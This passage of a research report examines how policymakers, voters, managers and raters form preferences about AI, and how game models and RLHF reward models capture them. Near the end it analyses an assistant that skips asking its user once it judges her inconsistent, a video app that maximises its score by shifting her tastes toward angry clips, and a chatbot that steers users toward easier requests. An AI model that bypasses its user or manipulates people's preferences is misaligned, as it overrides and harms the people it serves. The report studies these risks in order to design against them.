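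*Limits of Lobbying* measures something closer to decisions, the positions legislators take in public, though not on AI in particular. In four experiments in two state legislatures, three lobbyists gave legislators policy expertise. The study found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed the legislators' public positions, but the same expertise did have an effect when a legislative staffer provided it. Legislators therefore seem to care who informs them, whereas telling survey participants that an AI had written a message made no significant difference to its effect.

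### What officials say about regulating AI

More recent research on officials and AI seems to consist mainly of surveys. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

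The researchers drew a new random sample each year, so the surveys cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. A rise of 18 points could mean that 18 in every 100 officials became supporters, or that 30 became supporters and 12 stopped. Some officials had probably also left office and been replaced. A change in party balance does not explain the rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans.

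The share of officials who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 per cent. Much of the new support for regulation may therefore reflect changed beliefs about AI rather than changed values. Beliefs about AI explain the gap between the parties less well. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but still disagreed about policy, perhaps because they differ in what they value or in how well they expect government to regulate.

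Many officials may not have had a settled view. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. On 10 of 16 policy questions, at least a fifth chose the neutral answer. These questions had no "don't know" option, so a neutral answer could mean an official was indifferent, could not rank the alternatives, or had never thought about them.

*The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026), Povaddo's survey of 301 lawmakers, staffers, advocates and analysts, reports that 92 per cent of American policy experts and 70 per cent of European ones wanted more regulation. But such agreement can break down once legislators have to choose a particular rule.

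*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans; most Republicans preferred something softer. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

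Jacobson and colleagues also studied how particular bills passed. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial first argued that these tools could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters emphasised transparency instead. They also dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the bill eventually passed unanimously. Because the bill's content changed as well as the argument for it, the vote is not clear evidence of a framing effect.

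Some Colorado legislators who had loudly opposed a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI voted a year later to restrict facial recognition. A modeller who gave each legislator a single score for how much they like AI regulation would wrongly conclude that their preferences had reversed.

### What voters want, and whether it matters

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The preferences for government over company rules, and for international over national ones, were about a quarter as strong.

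The 12-point gap understates how often safety proposals won when paired with proposals that had the other aim. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice could not favour either aim. For the overall gap to be 12 points, safety proposals must have won by about 21 points in the other 57 per cent, or roughly 60 to 40.

A direct question gives a more lopsided result. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80 per cent of American voters put protecting the public first and 19 per cent put innovation first. The two surveys questioned different people, but the direct question also made the trade-off more obvious and gave respondents nothing else to consider. A candidate who counted on that 80 per cent to support any safety bill could be mistaken.

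Preferences also varied by country. In China, the preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies. Chinese respondents favoured national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Public demand for regulation is growing in the United States. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of respondents favoured more regulation in October, up 6 points from the previous December. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, is the worst fit for public preferences, including Americans' own.

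Matsusaka (2025) concludes that American elections usually select candidates whose ideology matches their district's, but that once elected, they mostly vote according to their own ideology, whatever their constituents want on a particular issue. If so, a poll of constituents about AI will do little to predict their legislator's vote. Voters would influence AI policy mainly by replacing legislators, so policy could change sharply after an election even if no legislator had changed her mind.

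### Bans and balancing in the EU AI Act

Legislators must also write rules about values that people are reluctant to trade. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, can be read as a combination of constraints and weighing. Article 5 bans some uses outright. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, however much money it would save, except for medical or safety reasons.

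Article 6 and Annex III identify high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, which the Act allows under certain conditions. Article 9 requires the companies that provide these systems to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Somebody has to judge what level is acceptable, and the Act does not specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. A strict priority for fundamental rights would rule out this judgement, because no benefit could justify even a tiny extra risk to those rights.

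Some of the bans also involve weighing. Article 5 generally prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for purposes such as finding abducted people and preventing an imminent threat to life. Before using an exception, the authorities must consider the harm that could result from not using the system and the consequences for the rights of everyone affected. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider each year whether the list of bans needs amending.

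A modeller could represent a regulator applying the Act as someone who first rules out the forbidden options and then weighs the rest. This model would describe the law rather than the preferences of the people who wrote it. A member of the European Parliament may have voted for a ban because she thought no benefit could justify the practice, or because she accepted the ban in exchange for something else.

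### The regulator in game models

Most game models give the regulator much simpler motives. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. The regulator receives a payoff of 4 whenever the user adopts the system, for example through taxes on sales. In one version, enforcing the rules lowers her payoff by 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer lowers it by another 0.5. The government also rewards her for catching an unsafe developer.

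Suppose this reward is 2.5 and the user always adopts. The table shows the regulator's payoffs.

| | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator enforces** | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| **Regulator is lenient** | 4 | 4 |

If a proportion q of developers are unsafe, a regulator who enforces rather than being lenient gains 1.5q and loses 0.5(1 − q), so she enforces only if q is above 25 per cent. When she enforces, she is better off if the developer is unsafe, because she then collects the reward.

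The regulator's payoff does not include harm to users. In the high-risk version, a user loses 0.4 by using an unsafe system. Making that loss ten times larger would not change the regulator's choice as long as users kept adopting AI systems.

Adding harm to her payoff would not be enough to fix this. In the model, users suffer the same harm from an unsafe system whether or not the regulator catches the developer, so caring about them gives her no extra reason to enforce. The modeller would also have to let enforcement prevent harm. Suppose it prevents a harm of 4, and the regulator gives this harm a weight of w compared with her own rewards and costs. She then enforces if

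q × (2 + 4w) > 0.5.

If w is 0, the threshold for q is still 25 per cent, and if w is 1, it falls to about 8 per cent. A regulator who finds every weight from 0 to 1 reasonable would enforce if more than 25 per cent of developers were unsafe and be lenient if fewer than about 8 per cent were. Between those thresholds, she could not rank enforcement and leniency.

Buscemi and colleagues can reply that users may protect themselves. In another version of their model, users know the regulator's reputation and adopt only if she enforces. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, while one who enforces against a safe developer earns 3.5. Harm to users now matters to the regulator indirectly, because it loses her their trust. But if enforcement costs 5, as in some of the simulations, she earns −1 by enforcing against a safe developer, so she prefers to be lenient even though no one adopts.

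*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) gives the regulator the same motives but adds commentators who can investigate. If the commentators reliably expose unsafe developers, users avoid unsafe products and the regulator saves money by doing nothing. If they expose lenient regulators instead, the regulator has a reason to enforce.

The misinformation model described at the start of this report does account for the damage, by lowering the regulator's payoff when the regulator fails to act. But a single payoff leaves out much of what the experiments and surveys suggest matters to officials, including which policy is already in force and what form a rule takes. It also treats an agency or a legislature as one person.

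### Whether procedure makes an agency steadier

A defender of the simple models could call this last simplification reasonable. Sheffer and colleagues tested politicians one at a time, without their staff, on questions they had to answer immediately. An agency writing an AI rule may hold hearings, commission analysis, publish its reasons and defend them in court. These steps could catch a framing effect before it influences the rule, for instance if an analyst restates "95 per cent safe" as "5 per cent harmful". The agency could then behave much more like a player with stable preferences than any of its members do.

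Courts can make it harder for an agency to reverse itself without explanation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled against the highway safety agency for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts without adequately justifying the change. A regulator who lost interest in AI safety would likewise need to adequately justify repealing a testing rule. The experiments on lobbying also suggest that legislators give more weight to analysis from their own staff than to the same analysis from an interested party.

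However, Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), written by two of the researchers who tested the politicians, points out that politicians make the same errors as other people even though they have expert advisers and regularly evaluate programmes. Experience with these procedures therefore does not stop individual politicians from making the errors. The experiment took the procedures away, though, so it does not show that they fail when officials use them.

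Colorado's 2024 AI law also did not last, even though it went through the full legislative procedure. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) reports that businesses and several state leaders strongly criticized the broad law, and that the state passed a successor in 2026 that supporters presented as a fix. The legislators may have learned from the criticism, or given more weight to keeping technology companies in the state. Either way, a model fitted to the 2024 vote would have predicted the wrong law two years later.

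Procedure can also make decisions steadier without making them better. If repealing a rule requires new hearings, new analysis and a defence in court, an agency may keep a bad rule because replacing it is too much work. Its analysts may rely on tests that a developer designed to win approval. An agency that must publish reasons can also have the same problem as the board whose majority accepted each condition for releasing a model but opposed the release. The agency's members might agree on a decision without a majority supporting any one reason for it, so the reasons they publish could be a poor guide to what they will decide next.

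## Users, adopters and the preference data they supply

Executives who want their companies to use AI depend on managers to put it to work, so a manager's decision about how much her team will use it matters. She makes that decision without holding hearings or publishing her reasons. Users also influence AI when they pick the better of two answers from a chatbot, because developers can use those choices to train AI systems.

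### What changed managers' plans

In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). One video described AI companies without discussing the effects of their products, another presented research on how AI raises productivity, and the third presented evidence that AI displaces workers.

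The displacement video lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI, and to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the comparison group's average, whereas about half would have if the video had no effect. Their hiring plans fell by 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant average effect on adoption or staffing plans, perhaps because most managers already thought well of AI. It made managers slightly more willing to argue for AI (by about 0.11 standard deviations), mainly those whose teams used it less.

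In response to the displacement video, these managers planned for both less AI and fewer employees. A manager who saw AI simply as a substitute for staff should have planned for more AI and fewer employees.

The video seems to have reduced managers' plans to adopt AI mostly by changing their beliefs about it. It lowered their ratings of AI's benefits by 0.41 standard deviations and raised their ratings of its risks by 0.52, but raised the importance they gave to ethics and employee welfare by only 0.16. Changes in perceived benefits and risks accounted for about 70 per cent of the fall in adoption plans. Controlling for the ethics measure barely changed the estimated effect. None of these measures explained much of the fall in hiring plans.

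However, the measures do not cleanly separate beliefs from values. In one item, managers reported whether their concerns about job disruption had increased. A manager could report an increase because she expected more disruption or because she had come to care more about the people it would hurt. The video also ended with a warning that adopting AI could put managers' own team members out of work, so it may have drawn their attention to something they already believed and cared about.

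Merritt and colleagues asked managers about their intentions straight after the video and did not track what they did later. In one of the experiments on political persuasion, only about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The results are therefore better evidence of how managers react to news about job losses than of how much AI their companies will use a year later.

### Working for an algorithm

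Researchers observed behaviour in a field experiment that began in February 2023. They advertised two tasks, one paying $3 and the other $1, to US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They told each worker which task she would get, telling some that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a member of staff had. In fact, the researchers assigned the tasks at random, and both involved the same work. Several days later, 1,502 workers completed a survey on whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols and whom to release on parole.

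Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied with it and put in less effort. But their views on public policy did not detectably change, even when the algorithm had turned them down for the better-paid task.

Participants rated experts' comments that were favourable to AI, unfavourable to AI or about fashion, and reading these comments did change some of their views. Compared with people who had read about fashion, those who had read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Even people who began as sceptics became more supportive after reading favourable comments. Views on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

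A modeller cannot infer a worker's policy preferences from how she behaves when an algorithm manages her. Only 15 per cent of these workers were familiar with ChatGPT, so people's views may be harder to change now.

### From choices to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

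P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

This is the logit model with the noise fixed at 1. If raters pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(73/27), or about 1. If they pick each answer 50 times, the scores are equal. A real reward model is a neural network, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

Suppose a rater must choose between a cautious answer to a medical question and a fuller but riskier one, and she cannot rank them. If she picks at random, the model gives the two answers equal scores, as it would if she were indifferent.

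The error appears when someone improves one of the answers. Let A+ be a clearer version of A, which she prefers to A 90 per cent of the time. She still cannot rank A+ against B, so she picks between them at random. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, because the two even splits require A, A+ and B to have equal scores. If she makes each comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores understate her preference for A+ over A, predicting that she will choose A+ 76 per cent of the time. They also predict that she will choose A+ over B 64 per cent of the time, although she cannot rank the two.

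### When people can toss a coin instead

People who cannot decide may not pick at random when they have to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked two groups of about 60 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs, while the other could also opt for a coin toss. The table totals the answers across all 15 pairs.

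| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could toss a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The less popular patient got 17 per cent of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could also toss a coin, that patient got 11 per cent if the coin tosses are ignored and 23 per cent if each counts as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from 17 per cent are statistically significant, so neither way of counting the coin tosses reproduces the forced choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have tossed a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when they had to choose.

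A reward model trained on forced choices would record people's indecision as a mild preference, and sometimes as a strong one. On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, which implies a score gap of 2.2. When people could toss a coin instead, 35 of 62 did.

McElfresh and colleagues use an invented vote to show that letting voters say they are undecided could change the winner. X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. When voters can say they are undecided, 7 do so, and Y wins by 5 votes to 4. This did not happen in their data, where the same patient led in both groups on every question.

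To find out why people hesitate, the researchers showed each member of a larger group 40 random pairs of patients and let them toss a coin instead of choosing. They then fitted several models to the answers of each of the 106 people who tossed a coin at least once. A model in which people hesitate when the patients seem about equally deserving fitted best for 29 of them, and one in which people hesitate when both patients seem highly deserving fitted best for another 22. A standard logit model fitted best for only five. A neural network fitted best for 30, but it doesn't explain why they hesitate. These classifications are rough because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers.

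Choosing to toss a coin may also express a preference. Like the official awarding computing time, some participants may have wanted to give both patients a fair chance, while others may have wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from the errors she makes in pursuing it. Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers. She may like long answers and choose well, like short answers and always choose wrongly, or not care and pick the longer one out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more choices does not show which is correct.

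The second explanation, "she picks what she likes least", is about as simple as the first, "she picks what she likes most", so it can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a general preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. A developer who accepted the first explanation would train the chatbot to write at length, while one who accepted the second would train it to be brief.

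Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A hurried rater might treat length as a quick sign of effort, but she has no similar reason to pick what she likes least. They also suggest giving more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. This assumption seems reasonable, though it does not come from the choices themselves. The extra weight could also backfire, because people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment took longest over the pairs they said they could not rank.

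An AI system that mistakes its user's indecision for error can also have a reason to bypass her. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which an AI assistant can act immediately, do nothing, or let the user decide whether it should act. They prove that a user who must choose between options she cannot rank will look irrational to the assistant, because she may choose differently next time.

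Suppose an action is worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if she does not, and the assistant is 80 per cent sure that she does. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If she answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, asking her and acting only if she says yes is worth 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.75, so the assistant asks. But if it has seen her reverse herself and estimates that she answers correctly only 60 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.4, so it acts without asking. This could be a mistake, because her earlier reversals may have involved only options she could not rank, while in this case she knows what she wants.

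### Systems that can change the preferences they are scored on

A reward model also usually assumes that the user's preferences stay the same while she uses the system. Suppose a video app chooses what to show a user each week for ten weeks, and its score is the sum of her weekly ratings. At first she rates documentaries 6 and angry political clips 3. After a week of watching the clips, her tastes change, and from then on she rates the clips 9 and documentaries 2.

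Ten weeks of documentaries score 60, and ten weeks of clips score 3 + 9 × 9 = 84. An app that maximises its score will therefore change her tastes, even if nobody designed it to manipulate her.

The app's owner could score every week by the user's original tastes, which give documentaries 60 and clips 30. Her new tastes give clips 90 and documentaries 20, so which videos score higher depends on which tastes the owner uses. L. A. Paul raised the same problem about becoming a parent, but here the app profits from the change in tastes.

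Always judging outcomes by the user's original tastes would also penalise an app that taught someone to enjoy difficult music. The owner could instead have the app look only one week ahead. It would then choose documentaries, but it would have no reason to teach her anything that takes longer than a week. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when a system can influence its user's preferences. They found that each either risked rewarding influence the user would not want or was too cautious to be useful.

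### Alternatives to a single score

#### Recording indecision

The simplest remedy is to let raters say that they cannot choose, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend. One of the models that McElfresh and colleagues tested shows how a developer could use such answers. It gives indecision a score of its own, λ. If d is the utility of one answer minus the utility of the other, then

P(undecided) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(d) + exp(−d)).

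When λ is 1, a rater is undecided 58 per cent of the time if the answers have equal utility and 27 per cent of the time if their utilities differ by 2.

This formula still treats indecision as a sign that two answers are nearly equal, which was the best explanation for only a minority of participants. A single "can't choose" button would not distinguish a rater who is torn from one who is indifferent, bored or not knowledgeable enough to judge. Developers could ask for a reason, but that would make each comparison slower and more expensive. Paid raters might also press the button to save effort, although developers could catch some of them by including pairs in which one answer is obviously better.

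Recording that a user is undecided also does not settle what the chatbot should do. It could show her both answers or ask what matters to her, but many users would find this tiresome if it happened often.

#### Keeping several utilities

A developer could instead keep a set of utility functions, as in a multi-utility representation, or give each answer a range of scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such representations because they can show which choices the user has not settled.

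Ranges are easier to store than separate utility functions but lose information. In the earlier example, the regulator's Rule X was worth between 5 and 6, depending on how much weight she gave safety, and the improved rule X+ was worth between 5.2 and 6.3. Because the ranges overlap, a system that stored only ranges could not determine which rule was better. With the separate utility functions, it could compare the rules at each weight and find that X+ is always worth more.

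Keeping separate functions takes more data and computation, and the chatbot still has to give one answer. If the developer chooses that answer by weighting the functions, the result is a single score again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people usually know how to trade one goal against another.

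Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest making the AI system's own preferences incomplete. A chatbot that tries to maximise its total score across users' requests could gain by persuading people to ask for easier things. To remove this incentive, the chatbot could rank the possible answers to each request but have no ranking between receiving one request and receiving another. They concede it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

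#### Norms for a role

Their more radical proposal is to stop treating preferences as the target. An AI system would instead follow standards suited to its role, as a good doctor does more than satisfy her patients' wishes. The people affected by the system would negotiate those standards. Under such standards, a video app could not use a viewer's later ratings to justify making her angry.

Some current training data come close to this. Raters often judge how well an answer follows the user's instructions, which is a judgement about a role rather than about everything the raters want. But raters can be as undecided about which answer better meets a standard as about which they prefer. People negotiating a standard may also disagree about it, and voting on it can produce the same cycles as the board's vote on release plans.

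Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, agree that preferences are a poor target. They point out that if someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. But they also criticise the written principles that some AI companies now use. Suppose a principle tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The principle does not settle which of these is helpful, and adding "be safe" could have side effects that are hard to foresee.

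Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's reasons in a more structured form. In one method they describe, which some of them helped develop, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks people what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, instead of which response they prefer. The questions are meant to get past slogans such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life" to considerations that people on both sides might share.

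They admit that approaches like theirs are "still mostly theoretical". Someone who has never thought about the case may construct her answer during the interview, much as Ariely and colleagues' students constructed prices for wine and keyboards. Because the interviewer is an AI, it could influence the values it is supposed to record. Developers could test for this by having differently worded chatbots interview similar people and checking whether the interviews produce the same values.
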